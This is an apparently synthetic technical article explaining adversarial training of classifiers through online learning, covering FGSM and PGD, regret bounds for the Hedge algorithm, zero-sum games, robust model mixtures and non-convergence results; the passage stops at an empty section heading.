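# Adversarial training as online learning and multiplicative weights

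## Adversarial training, regret and the Hedge algorithm

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to withstand inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. At every step, the trainer looks for small changes to the data that raise the model's loss (the number that measures how wrong its answers are), then fits the model to the changed data. Online learning, an older branch of theory, studies how well a player can do when choosing repeatedly against an opponent, with no assumptions about how the opponent behaves. In both, one side commits to a choice, the other responds in the most damaging way it can, and the exchange repeats. For linear models, the steps of adversarial training are numerically identical to those of known online algorithms.

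### The training objective and the usual loop

Adversarial training grew out of a weakness in image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel value of a photograph by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, gave the photograph a different label. Their explanation starts from a linear classifier, which scores an input x by the product w·x. An attacker who moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight changes the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This change grows with the number of coordinates, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. Under such an attack, with ε = 0.25 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, the error of a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s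 rose from 1.6% to 99%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal of training against such attacks into one formula. Write θ for the model's parameters, J(θ, x, y) for its loss on an input x with correct label y, and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker makes to the input. The attacker has a budget ε, which caps the size of δ in some norm; the most common choice is the max norm, which caps the change to each coordinate separately. For n training examples the trainer wants

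min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the worst perturbation of each example for a fixed model, and the outer minimisation is the training. Because the maximum is over all perturbations within the budget, a value near zero would guarantee that none of them fools the model on those examples, whatever attack is used.

For a neural network the exact inner maximum is usually too expensive to compute, so trainers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, replaces the loss by its tangent at x. The tangent rises by ∇ₓJ·δ, and under a max-norm budget this product is largest when every coordinate moves the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign:

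δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst attack with one gradient computation, because δ affects the loss only through w·δ. This attack lowers the signed score y(w·x + b) of every example by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size a and corrects course after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + a · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)) ),

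where Π moves the point back to the nearest one within the budget. The full training loop runs as follows. Take a batch of examples, perturb each of them by FGSM or PGD against the current θ, and then take an ordinary gradient step on θ as though the perturbed inputs were the data. The next batch gets fresh perturbations, computed against the new θ. The gradient step treats δ as a constant. Danskin's theorem, a standard result about functions defined as a maximum, justifies this when the inner maximiser is exact and unique, and PGD offers neither assurance for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues noted a related point about FGSM: the sign function has derivative zero wherever it has one, so the trainer's gradient contains no information about how the attacker will react to a change in θ.

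In their experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial training cut one type of network's error on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size, plus or minus ε on each pixel, left the error at 86.2%, so the gain came from choosing perturbations to do harm. Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD and reported more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst perturbation a gradient method can reach, though they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a rare and much worse one.

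Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that adversarial training can be interpreted as learning to play an adversarial game. Online learning provides the terms to specify that game and describe how well each side plays it.

### Repeated choice and regret

Roth's *Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)* starts with the simplest setting, in which a learner faces N options for T rounds. In round t, the learner divides one unit of weight among the options, giving option i the share pₜ(i). The opponent, who knows these shares, then assigns each option a loss ℓₜ(i) between 0 and 1. The learner incurs the weighted average loss Σᵢ pₜ(i)ℓₜ(i) and sees all the losses. The shares can also represent the probabilities with which the learner draws a single option.

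Statistical learning theory would assume at this point that the losses come from some fixed distribution. Online learning does not; Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, describes the field as regret minimisation under worst-case assumptions. The price is that no learner can promise a small total loss. Sanches Portella (2019), in *Online Convex Optimization*, gives the reason: an opponent who knows the learner's rule can charge 1 to whatever the learner is about to pick and 0 to everything else. The theory therefore measures the learner against a benchmark that faces the same losses. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed option in hindsight:

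Regret = Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i)ℓₜ(i) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i).

The benchmark is chosen in hindsight but must stay the same in every round. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

The obvious strategy is follow-the-leader (FTL), which plays whichever option has the smallest total loss so far. Roth gives a sequence of losses that defeats it. There are two options, and their losses are (½, 0) in the first round, then (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and so on. Suppose the learner begins with the first option and loses ½. The second option now leads, so the learner switches to it and loses 1. The first option then leads by ½, so the learner switches back and loses 1 again. After T rounds the learner's total loss is T − ½, while either option, held throughout, would have lost about T/2, so regret grows in proportion to T.

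Roth also proves that FTL's regret is at most the sum, over all rounds, of the loss from its current choice minus the loss its *next* choice would have had in the same round. FTL's regret can therefore be large only if it changes its choice often.

### Regularisation, Hedge and online gradient descent

Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) damps the jumps with a penalty R. In round t it plays the p that minimises

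Σ over past rounds s of p·ℓₛ + (1/η) R(p),

where the step η sets how much the past losses count against the penalty. Different penalties produce different algorithms, and two of them matter for adversarial training.

Take first the negative entropy, R(p) = Σᵢ p(i) ln p(i), which is lowest when the shares are equal and highest when one option has everything. Write L(i) for the total past loss of option i. The shares must sum to one, so add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to p(i) to zero:

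L(i) + (1/η)(ln p(i) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for p(i) gives the Hedge algorithm, in which each option's share is proportional to exp(−ηL(i)), where L(i) is its total past loss, and the shares are scaled to sum to one. Each round adds ℓₜ(i) to the total, so the learner can also update by multiplying the old weight by exp(−ηℓₜ(i)) and rescaling, which is why the algorithm is also called multiplicative weights. Roth's version multiplies by 1 − ηℓₜ(i) instead, which is nearly the same when η is small.

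For the second penalty, let the choice be a vector w anywhere in space, let the loss in round s be gₛ·w for some vector gₛ, and take R(w) = ½‖w‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives wₜ = −η(g₁ + … + gₜ₋₁), and hence

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ.

This is online gradient descent. When the losses are convex but not linear, the learner uses the gradient at the current point as gₜ. Convexity ensures that the regret on the true losses is no larger than the regret on the linear losses defined by these gradients. With a tuned step size, the regret against any fixed vector grows as √T times the length of that vector times the length of the largest gradient, and does not otherwise depend on the number of dimensions.

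So Hedge and gradient descent are one rule under two penalties. The first multiplies and the second adds.

### How good Hedge is

With N options, losses in [0, 1] and a step tuned to the number of rounds, Hedge has regret of at most

√(T ln N / 2).

The proof follows a single quantity, the sum W of the unscaled weights exp(−ηL(i)). It starts at N, because every total loss starts at zero. In round t it shrinks by the factor Σᵢ pₜ(i) exp(−ηℓₜ(i)). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, caps this factor at exp(−η × (what the learner pays in round t) + η²/8). Multiplying over all rounds,

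W at the end ≤ N · exp(−η × (learner's total loss) + η²T/8).

On the other side, W is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as the term that belongs to the best option, exp(−η × (best option's total loss)). Put the two inequalities together, take logarithms and divide by η:

Regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A larger step size η makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), where their sum is √(T ln N / 2).

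Roth proves a slightly weaker bound, 2√(T ln N), for his version by the same kind of argument. These bounds are useful because they depend on N only through its logarithm. With 1,000 options and 10,000 rounds, the sharper bound is about 186, or less than 0.02 per round, and it rises only to about 263 with a million options. The computation per round grows in proportion to N, however, because the learner must update every weight.

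Damping limits Hedge's loss on the sequence that made FTL fail. For T = 100 and two options, the tuned step is about 0.24. The two options' cumulative losses never differ by more than ½, so after the first round Hedge always has about 53% of its weight on the option that is about to incur a loss of 1. Its total loss is about 52.7, compared with 99.5 for FTL and 49.5 for the better fixed option. Hedge's regret is therefore about 3.2, below the bound of 5.9.

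In a smaller example with three options, A, B and C, and η = ln 2, a loss of 1 halves an option's weight and a loss of 0 leaves it unchanged.

| Round | Shares played (A, B, C) | Losses (A, B, C) | Learner pays | Weights after the round, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 |
| 3 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |

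The learner's total loss is 1.82. B, the best option in hindsight, has a total loss of 1, so the regret is 0.82. The learner did badly in round 2 because it had just moved weight towards B, and B then lost. But it had moved only part of the weight, and B still had as much weight as A at the start of round 3. The final weights depend only on the total losses. A and C have each lost twice and have weight 1/4, while B has lost once and has weight 1/2. A player who wants large payoffs instead of small losses runs the same algorithm with the sign in the exponent reversed, so that the options with the highest totals gain weight.

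### Zero-sum games and moving second

So far the opponent has had no stated aim. In a zero-sum game, one player wins whatever the other loses, so the opponent aims to make the other player's loss as large as possible. A best response is the choice that does best against the opponent's current play, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices.

Suppose a defender owns two models and an attacker knows two attacks, each of which breaks exactly one of the models. If the defender announces a single model, the attacker wins every time. If the defender instead announces that a fair coin will pick the model, and tosses it only after the attack is chosen, the defender loses half the time whatever the attacker does. Neither side can do better than one half, whichever has to announce its strategy first. More generally, by the minimax theorem, a player who can randomise loses nothing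 by committing to a strategy first in a zero-sum game with finitely many choices. The theorem extends to continuous choices if both sets of choices are convex, closed and bounded, and the payoff is convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's. Roth derives the theorem from the existence of no-regret algorithms, and similar reasoning leads from low regret to robustness.

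When a program simulates such a game, the players take turns within each round, so one of them actually moves second. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (Wang, Abernethy and Levy, 2021), which rebuilds many optimisation methods from pairs of online learners, marks the rules for this player with a plus sign. FTL+ picks the action that minimises the total loss up to *and including* the current round. FTRL+ minimises that total plus a penalty. The player can also ignore past rounds and best-respond to the current loss.

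Knowing the current round's loss before choosing helps a great deal. A short induction shows that FTL+ never has positive regret. Suppose that through round T − 1 its total loss is at most that of any fixed choice, and so at most that of z, the choice it makes in round T. Since it plays z in round T, its total loss through round T is at most that of z, which by definition has the smallest total loss of any fixed choice over those T rounds. On the sequence where FTL loses almost 1 per round, FTL+ has zero loss. For FTRL+ with the entropy penalty, the bound of Wang and colleagues implies regret of at most (ln N)/η. This is the first of the two terms in Hedge's bound, so the second term, ηT/8, comes from choosing before the current loss is known.

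In adversarial training, the attacker computes perturbations for the current parameters, and the trainer then takes a gradient step on the perturbed examples. In the simplest reading, the attacker uses PGD to approximate a best response and the trainer runs online gradient descent. Hedge does not appear in this reading because neither player keeps a list of options with weights to multiply. But a defender could spread weight over many models, an attacker over many perturbations, or some player over the training examples. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the training of a linear classifier on n examples as a game with n + 2 players, all but one of whom can move by a "plus" rule. The training program itself stores only a parameter vector and the current perturbations. Applying Hedge to adversarial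 training therefore requires specifying who the players are, what their options are and whose weights are multiplied.

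## How low regret produces a robust mixture of models

One way to use Hedge in adversarial training is to give the learner N candidate models as its options. In each round, the learner divides its weight among the models, and the attacker chooses perturbations for the training examples. If the learner has low regret and the attacker finds the worst perturbation in every round, the average of the learner's mixtures over all rounds is nearly as robust as the best mixture of the candidates. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights*, proved the underlying result for repeated games in general, with bounds that hold against any opponent.

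### The theorem and its proof

Let δ stand for a whole list of perturbations, one for each training example, and write ℓ(h, δ) for the average loss of model h when the attacker applies that list. Losses lie between 0 and 1, as they do when ℓ is the fraction of examples that h misclassifies. For a mixture P, ℓ(P, δ) is the expected loss when the learner draws a model from P after the attacker has fixed δ. The value of the game, v, is the lowest worst-case loss that any mixture achieves:

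v = min over P of [ max over δ of ℓ(P, δ) ].

In round t, Hedge gives the learner a mixture Pₜ. The attacker computes the δₜ that maximises ℓ(Pₜ, δ), and the learner then evaluates every candidate on δₜ and updates the weights. After T rounds the learner outputs the uniform mixture P̄, which draws a round at random and then draws a model from that round's mixture. Its worst-case loss satisfies

max over δ of ℓ(P̄, δ)
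≤ (1/T) Σₜ [ max over δ of ℓ(Pₜ, δ) ]
= (1/T) Σₜ ℓ(Pₜ, δₜ)
= min over h of [ (1/T) Σₜ ℓ(h, δₜ) ] + Regret/T
≤ v + Regret/T.

The first inequality holds because an attacker who must use one δ against all the rounds' mixtures does no better than an attacker who can choose a new δ for each. The next line uses the assumption that δₜ is a best response, and the line after that rearranges the definition of regret. For the last step, take the mixture that achieves v. Its loss is at most v against every δ, so its average loss against δ₁, …, δ_T is also at most v, and the best single candidate's average loss is no higher.

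By the second line of this chain, the average loss that the attacker actually inflicted is an upper limit on the worst-case loss of P̄, and the learner can compute this limit without knowing v. If each attack falls short of the worst one by at most γ, the limit rises by γ. Nobody knows γ when PGD attacks a deep network, so the guarantee there depends on how good the attack is.

An average is also never smaller than its smallest term, so at least one round's mixture meets the same bound by itself, though the proof doesn't guarantee that it is the last round's. In *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training*, Zuzic, Wang and colleagues (2020) select the round with the lowest worst-case loss in their account of Hedge against a best-responding adversary.

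Without its regret term, the third line is the learner's loss when it best-responds to the attacker's average play. So committing first raises the learner's loss by at most Regret/T, which goes to zero as T grows. Freund and Schapire use this argument, with the same algorithm, to give a short proof of the minimax theorem.

### Rounds, candidates and the halving algorithm

With Hedge's bound on regret, Regret/T is at most √(ln N / (2T)). To bring this below a tolerance γ, the learner needs

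T ≥ ln N / (2γ²).

For a million candidates and a tolerance of γ = 0.05, that is 13.8 / 0.005, or about 2,760 rounds. A tolerance of 0.01 requires 25 times as many.

The number of rounds is manageable, but each round requires too much computation. The learner must evaluate all million candidates on the perturbed training set, which comes to nearly three billion evaluations over 2,760 rounds, and the attacker must find the worst perturbation against a weighted mixture of models. Neural networks make this infeasible. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. The logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so the formula gives about 4.4 billion rounds, but no computer could store a weight for every setting. Hedge over models is therefore practical when the list of models is short, or when some structure makes the list unnecessary.

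Far fewer rounds suffice if the learner knows that some candidate never fails under any allowed perturbation. The halving algorithm uses this for problems with two labels. The learner predicts by majority vote among the candidates that have made no mistake so far. The attacker looks for a perturbed example that the vote gets wrong, and the learner then deletes every candidate that voted for the wrong label. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so after M mistakes at most N/2^M are left. The perfect candidate is never deleted, so 1 ≤ N/2^M and M ≤ log₂ N. For a million candidates, log₂ N is 19.9, so the vote makes at most 19 mistakes.

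Once an exact attacker finds no further mistake, the current vote is robust on the training examples, so the learner does not need to average over past rounds or randomise. It can skip these steps because it can permanently discard a candidate after one failure. If no candidate is perfect, the learner could discard the best model this way, so Hedge's gradual reduction of weights is safer.

### Giving the weights to the attacker

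The learner can avoid listing models if the two players swap roles. The attacker now runs Hedge over perturbations, and the learner best-responds with an ordinary training routine, which needs only a set of weighted examples. In round t the attacker plays a mixture Qₜ of perturbations, and the routine returns the model hₜ with the lowest expected loss against Qₜ. That loss is at most v, because the best mixture of models loses at most v to any attack, and the best single model against Qₜ does at least as well against it as that mixture. Because the attacker has low regret, no fixed perturbation δ would have caused much more total loss on h₁, …, h_T than the attacker's mixtures did. So the uniform mixture of these T models again has a worst-case loss of at most v + Regret/T, where the regret is now the attacker's.

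The learner has to keep all T models. Zuzic and colleagues illustrate why with rock-paper-scissors. "Always rock" is a best response to an opponent who plays the three moves equally often, but an opponent who knows about it wins every time. Similarly, a model that does as well as possible against the hardest mixture of attacks may still be very weak against one of them.

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, give a full version of this scheme, building on an algorithm that Feige, Mansour and Schapire published in 2015 for two-label problems. Each input x has at most k possible corruptions. These need not be small changes in any norm, and one of their motivating cases is a spammer who rewrites messages to get past a filter. The algorithm starts with equal shares on the k corruptions of each input. It then repeats two steps:

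1. The training routine finds the model with the lowest error on the corrupted inputs, weighted by the current shares.
2. The attacker multiplies the weight of each corruption by 1 + η × (the loss it caused), and rescales the weights within each input so that they sum to one.

The theorem that Attias and colleagues restate from the 2015 work says that T ≥ 4n ln k / γ² rounds, where n is the number of training inputs, are enough to bring both players' average strategies within γ of optimal on the training sample. With n = 1,000 inputs, k = 10 corruptions of each, and γ = 0.05, that is about 3.7 million rounds. But far fewer are enough, because the learner's loss is an average over inputs and the attacker can run a separate copy of Hedge on each one. Averaging the n regret bounds gives ln k / (2γ²) rounds, which doesn't depend on n and is 461 for the same numbers.

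Attias and colleagues' own contribution concerns new data. They show that a sample of order

(1/γ²) · ( k log k · VC(H) + log(1/failure probability) )

is large enough for the robust error of every mixture on the sample to be within γ of its robust error on fresh inputs. VC(H), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that the models in the class H can label in every possible way. The earlier bound grew as 1/γ⁴ and with the logarithm of the number of models, so it did not cover infinite classes. The new one does, at the price of growing slightly faster than k. That is harmless for a handful of known rewrites. For a 784-pixel digit image in which each pixel may go up by ε, down by ε or stay put, k is 3⁷⁸⁴. Hedge would still need only about 172,000 rounds, because ln k is 861, but neither the list of weights nor the sample size would be feasible.

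The other strong assumption is an exact training routine. Minimising the number of misclassified examples is computationally hard in general, even for linear classifiers. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier, Singer and Syrgkanis, 2017) requires only an approximate routine. In its method, as described in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (Pokutta and Xu, 2017), the attacker runs exponential weights over a finite set of scenarios, and the learner minimises its loss under the whole resulting distribution. If the routine always gets within a factor C of the lowest possible loss, then hₜ loses at most C·v in each round, and the mixture's worst-case loss is at most C·v + Regret/T. The loss need not be convex in the model's parameters. The guarantee is less useful when v is large. With C = 1.5, a best possible robust error of 4% gives a guarantee of 6%, but 40%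 gives 60%, which is worse than guessing between two labels.

### Attacks built from the same theorem

A run of Hedge over models produces a useful average for the attacker as well as for the learner. Since every Pₜ has a worst-case loss of at least v, the attacker inflicts a loss of at least v in each round. The learner's low regret then implies that every candidate model has an average loss of at least v − Regret/T against δ₁, …, δ_T. An attacker who picks one of these perturbations at random therefore has a nearly optimal attack against anyone who chooses among the candidate models.

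Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, use this to attack a defender who randomises among several classifiers. The weights are on the classifiers, as in the first version of the theorem, and the attacker best-responds to them. Each image is a separate game, with a budget on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Most of the paper is about computing the best response. With n classifiers and k labels, the space of perturbed images splits into at most kⁿ regions (243 for five classifiers and three labels), within which no classifier's answer changes. For linear classifiers these regions are convex, so an exact attacker can search them one at a time, using convex optimisation to find the point in each that is nearest to the original image. If the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the input, finding the best response is NP-hard.

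For larger problems, Perdomo and Singer run PGD on a weighted sum of "reverse hinge" losses. For a two-label linear classifier, this loss is max{ y(w·(x + δ) + b), 0 }. It is zero whenever the classifier is wrong, so making a fooled classifier more wrong does not reduce the loss further. They prove that for linear classifiers the method approaches a best response whenever some allowed perturbation fools all the classifiers at once, but they have no such proof for neural networks.

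The attacks targeted 100 images that all the classifiers had originally labelled correctly. The table shows how often the classifier that best withstood the attack on each image still labelled it correctly.

| Attack | Five linear classifiers (digits 0–2) | Five ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single classifier | 100% | 99% |
| Attack on the averaged classifier | 55% | 55% |
| One best response to equal weights | 30% | 36% |
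| Hedge, with PGD as best response | 52% | 24.2% |
| Hedge, with exact best response | 16.8% | not computable |

An attack on one network barely affects at least one of the other four, so choosing a model at random looks like a defence. Most of that protection disappears when the attacker targets all five. In the linear column, Hedge with PGD did worse than a single exact response, which shows how much the theorem depends on its best responses. However, the five networks were ordinary pretrained ones, not trained to cover each other's weaknesses. The results are therefore evidence against randomising over whatever models are available, but only weak evidence about mixtures constructed as the theorem describes.

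### When the attacker can see the draw

Every version so far lets one player randomise and assumes that the other responds to the probabilities. Pokutta and Xu argue that several papers had been careless about this assumption. They call an opponent *anticipatory* if its move in round t can depend on the learner's random draw in that round, and *non-anticipatory* if it can depend only on earlier draws. A *strong* learner has low regret even against anticipatory opponents, while a *weak* learner has low regret only against non-anticipatory ones. Hedge is strong if it outputs its weighted average, because there is no draw to anticipate, but weak if it samples one option from its weights. Their rule of thumb is that deterministic algorithms such as online gradient descent are strong and algorithms that need randomness are weak.

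The earlier coin-tossing example, with two models and two attacks, shows how the regret bound can fail. If the attacker chooses after seeing the toss, the learner loses every round. The better of the two fixed models would have lost at most half the rounds, so regret is at least T/2. The uniform mixture of past draws might still be good in this game, since it would contain both models about equally. Pokutta and Xu therefore construct a case in which the mixture also fails.

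One player picks a vector u from the triangle with corners (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 1). The other picks x from the triangle with corners (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0), and wants the product u·x to be high whatever u is. Choosing x = (0, 0) guarantees a score of 0. Suppose the first player uses follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the past totals and picks the leader, and the second player sees each pick before responding. The pick is always a corner. The best replies to the three corners are (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 1), and they score 1, 3 and 1, so the second player scores at least 1 in every round. But the average reply lies on the line between (0, 1) and (−2, −1), where the best guaranteed score is −1/5, so it is worse than the zero vector however many rounds are played. Under a method that Ben-Tal, Hazan, Koren and Mannor published in 2015, the scores from each round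 would wrongly imply that the average guarantees nearly 1.

In adversarial training, the corresponding mistake would be to draw one perturbation per example from the attacker's Hedge weights and fit the model perfectly to that draw. The routine has to minimise the loss over the whole weighted set, as the methods of Chen and colleagues and of Attias and colleagues do.

After training, too, the bound on P̄ covers an attacker who knows the mixture but fixes the perturbation before the model is drawn. If the system keeps the same drawn model for a while, an attacker who can send repeated queries may work out which model is in use. The expected loss can then rise to the average of the separate models' worst-case losses. In the coin-tossing example, that average is 1, although the mixture's guarantee is ½.

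A defender who cannot keep the draw secret can instead use the models' weighted majority vote, which involves no randomness. The vote is wrong on a perturbed input only if models with at least half the weight are wrong there, so its error on any input is at most twice the mixture's expected error. The vote's robust error is therefore at most 2(v + Regret/T). If v is 5%, this guarantees an error of at most roughly 10%. If v is ½ or more, the bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing. Boosting also turns a mixture into a vote to build one accurate classifier from many weak ones. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996), an earlier paper on the same algorithm, drew this connection.

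### Why the latest model has no guarantee

People who train networks adversarially usually keep only the final parameters. The theorem doesn't cover those parameters on their own, because low regret constrains a player's average play, which can converge even if its current play never does.

In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study two players who both run FTRL in a zero-sum game in continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps. They prove that if the game has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other) in which both players give every option some weight, then almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The result holds for Hedge, for the gradient-like version with a squared penalty, and for pairs of players with different penalties. Each player's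 average regret meanwhile falls as 1/t, faster than is possible in the worst case with discrete rounds.

The coin-tossing game makes the cycle visible. Let p be the learner's share on the first model and q the attacker's share on the attack that breaks it. Under continuous-time Hedge, the log-odds of p fall at the rate 2q − 1, because the learner moves away from the model under attack, and the log-odds of q rise at the rate 2p − 1. From these two rates it follows that ln[p(1 − p)] changes at the rate (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and ln[q(1 − q)] at exactly the opposite rate. The product

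p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)

therefore never changes. At the equilibrium, where both shares are ½, it equals 0.0625. A game that starts with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 has a product of 0.04 and keeps it, so p swings between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. The worst-case loss of the learner's current mixture is the larger of p and 1 − p, which keeps returning to 0.8. The time average of p tends to ½, whose worst-case loss is the best possible. With discrete rounds and a fixed step the product shrinks every time the shares move, so the swings get wider.

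Mertikopoulos and colleagues find that, in general, play ends up wandering among the options that some equilibrium uses. It converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it, a requirement they call fairly restrictive.

The usual attacker best-responds, however, which can prevent cycling. If the attacker in the coin-tossing game always attacks the model with more weight, a Hedge learner drifts towards p = ½ from any starting point and then stays within about one step of it. So adversarial training doesn't always lead to cycling, but because it can, we shouldn't infer anything about the latest model from low regret alone.

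When both players best-respond without damping, the swings can be as large as the game allows. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies such a case with a linear classifier. The features are independent given the label, and feature i has mean +μᵢ for one class and −μᵢ for the other. The attacker may move each feature by at most ε. In each round, the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, then the learner fully refits a support vector machine (a linear classifier trained with a margin-based loss and a penalty on large weights) to the perturbed data.

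Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if its mean is smaller than ε. If such a feature has a positive weight, the attacker shifts it by ε against the label. This makes its mean for the positive class μᵢ − ε, which is below zero, so the learner's new fit never gives it a positive weight. In the next round the attacker reverses the shift, and the weight is no longer negative. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the learner puts substantial weight on them in every round and training never converges.

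A stable solution still exists. If the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, the feature carries no signal and the learner gives it zero weight. The attacker then gains nothing from a larger shift. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, and that it ignores all non-robust features. Alternating best responses do not reach an equilibrium because the attacker always shifts by the full ε, which gives the learner a usable signal with the opposite sign.

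Their synthetic experiment had 2,000 non-robust features and one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time. Alternating training had 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Minimising the worst-case loss directly, with the formula for the worst perturbation substituted into the objective, gave 70% on both. In a second test, on handwritten 0s and 1s, the direct method had about 80% robust accuracy after ten rounds, compared with about 20% for alternating training.

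Those digit runs took five gradient steps per round, and the number of steps matters a great deal. With a single step per attack, the two methods performed about equally well. Balcan and colleagues found this surprising, but it follows from Danskin's theorem, since the first step after each attack is also a step on the worst-case loss. The methods differ only from the second step on, when alternating training fits the model to an out-of-date attack. One extra step reduced alternating training's robust accuracy by 10%, and two reduced it by almost 20%. The usual loop takes one step per attack, so it is much closer to a low-regret learner than to the best-responding learner in the theorem about non-convergence.

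If the loss is convex in the parameters, Pokutta and Xu's version of the theorem lets the learner keep the guarantee with a single model by averaging the parameter vectors. By convexity, the averaged vector's loss under any attack is at most the average loss of the individual vectors. The loss need not be concave in the perturbation. In their other version, both players choose at the same time, each with its own low-regret algorithm, and the bound is v plus the sum of the two regrets divided by T. Balcan and colleagues' game meets the convexity condition, so online gradient descent with averaging would work where alternating best responses fail. For linear classifiers under suitable losses, the trained vector is a weighted sum of the learner's plays, so keeping the last model means keeping the average.

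Deep networks lack this convexity, so averaging two good parameter vectors can produce a useless network. The learner must instead store the separate models, or at least test them all against a strong attack and keep the best. For the earlier example with 461 rounds, that means training 461 networks.

Zuzic and colleagues store past attacks instead, which take less space. They train one network to make decisions and another to generate difficult inputs, and keep a growing collection of the worst inputs found. Each step trains the first network on whichever of 100 stored inputs it handles worst, so an old weakness cannot return unnoticed for long. They acknowledge that this only loosely follows the theory, because they use plain gradient descent in place of Hedge.

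They also show that one network can hold a mixture if its output is a probability distribution. In the ski-rental problem, a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last must decide each day whether to rent or buy skis. Using the best randomised strategy, the skier pays at most about 1.582 times what a skier with perfect foresight would pay. Their network outputs the probability of having bought by each date, and the adversary here searches a fine grid of season lengths. After a few minutes of training, the worst ratio was about 1.59.

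### When the training loss is not the error

The theorem assumes a zero-sum game, in which both players share a single loss. In practice, people care about errors, but the training loop uses a smooth surrogate for them, such as cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label). In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), Robey, Latorre and colleagues object to using the surrogate for both players. The learner can sensibly minimise a surrogate that is never smaller than the error, because lowering this upper bound reduces how large the error can be. The attacker has no such guarantee, since raising the bound need not raise the error.

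An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss a perturbation that causes a misclassification. With three labels, for example, one perturbation might leave the model with probabilities of 0.40 for the correct label and 0.30 for each of the others. The cross-entropy is 0.92, but the model still classifies the input correctly. A second perturbation gives 0.45 to the correct label and 0.55 to one wrong label. The cross-entropy is only 0.80, but the model misclassifies the input. The attacker chooses the first perturbation because its cross-entropy is higher, and reports that the attack failed.

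The objection is right about the attack, but the regret argument survives a change in the attacker's goal. Write e for the error and s for a surrogate that is at least as large as e everywhere. Let the attacker choose δₜ to maximise the error of Pₜ, and let the learner have low regret measured in s. Then

max over δ of e(P̄, δ)
≤ (1/T) Σₜ e(Pₜ, δₜ)
≤ (1/T) Σₜ s(Pₜ, δₜ)
≤ vₛ + Regret/T,

where vₛ is the value of the game in which both sides play for s. The steps are the same as before, with one extra inequality to pass from e to s. The mixture still has a guarantee against every attack, including attacks that aim at errors.

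The learner can no longer be sure that the result is close to the best possible, because vₛ can be much larger than the lowest robust error. A misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is a valid s. If the average worst-case cross-entropy is 0.5, this guarantees only that the robust error is at most about 72%. Hedge's regret bound also requires losses in a fixed range, and cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the learner would have to cap it.

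Attias and colleagues' algorithm has no such gap when both sides use classification error, but it then needs the exact training routine that neural networks lack. Perdomo and Singer instead give the attacker a reverse hinge loss, which reaches zero precisely when a classifier is wrong. In the three-label case above, the attacker would therefore choose the second perturbation.

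## Gradient descent on the exponential loss as Hedge over training examples

The methods described so far keep an explicit list of weights over models or perturbations, which is often too long to store. When the model is a linear classifier and the loss is exponential, gradient descent runs Hedge without such a list. Hedge's options are the training examples, and their weights appear inside the gradient. This correspondence holds even on unperturbed data, where it is easiest to see because the game has only two players and neither chooses perturbations.

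### The weights inside the gradient

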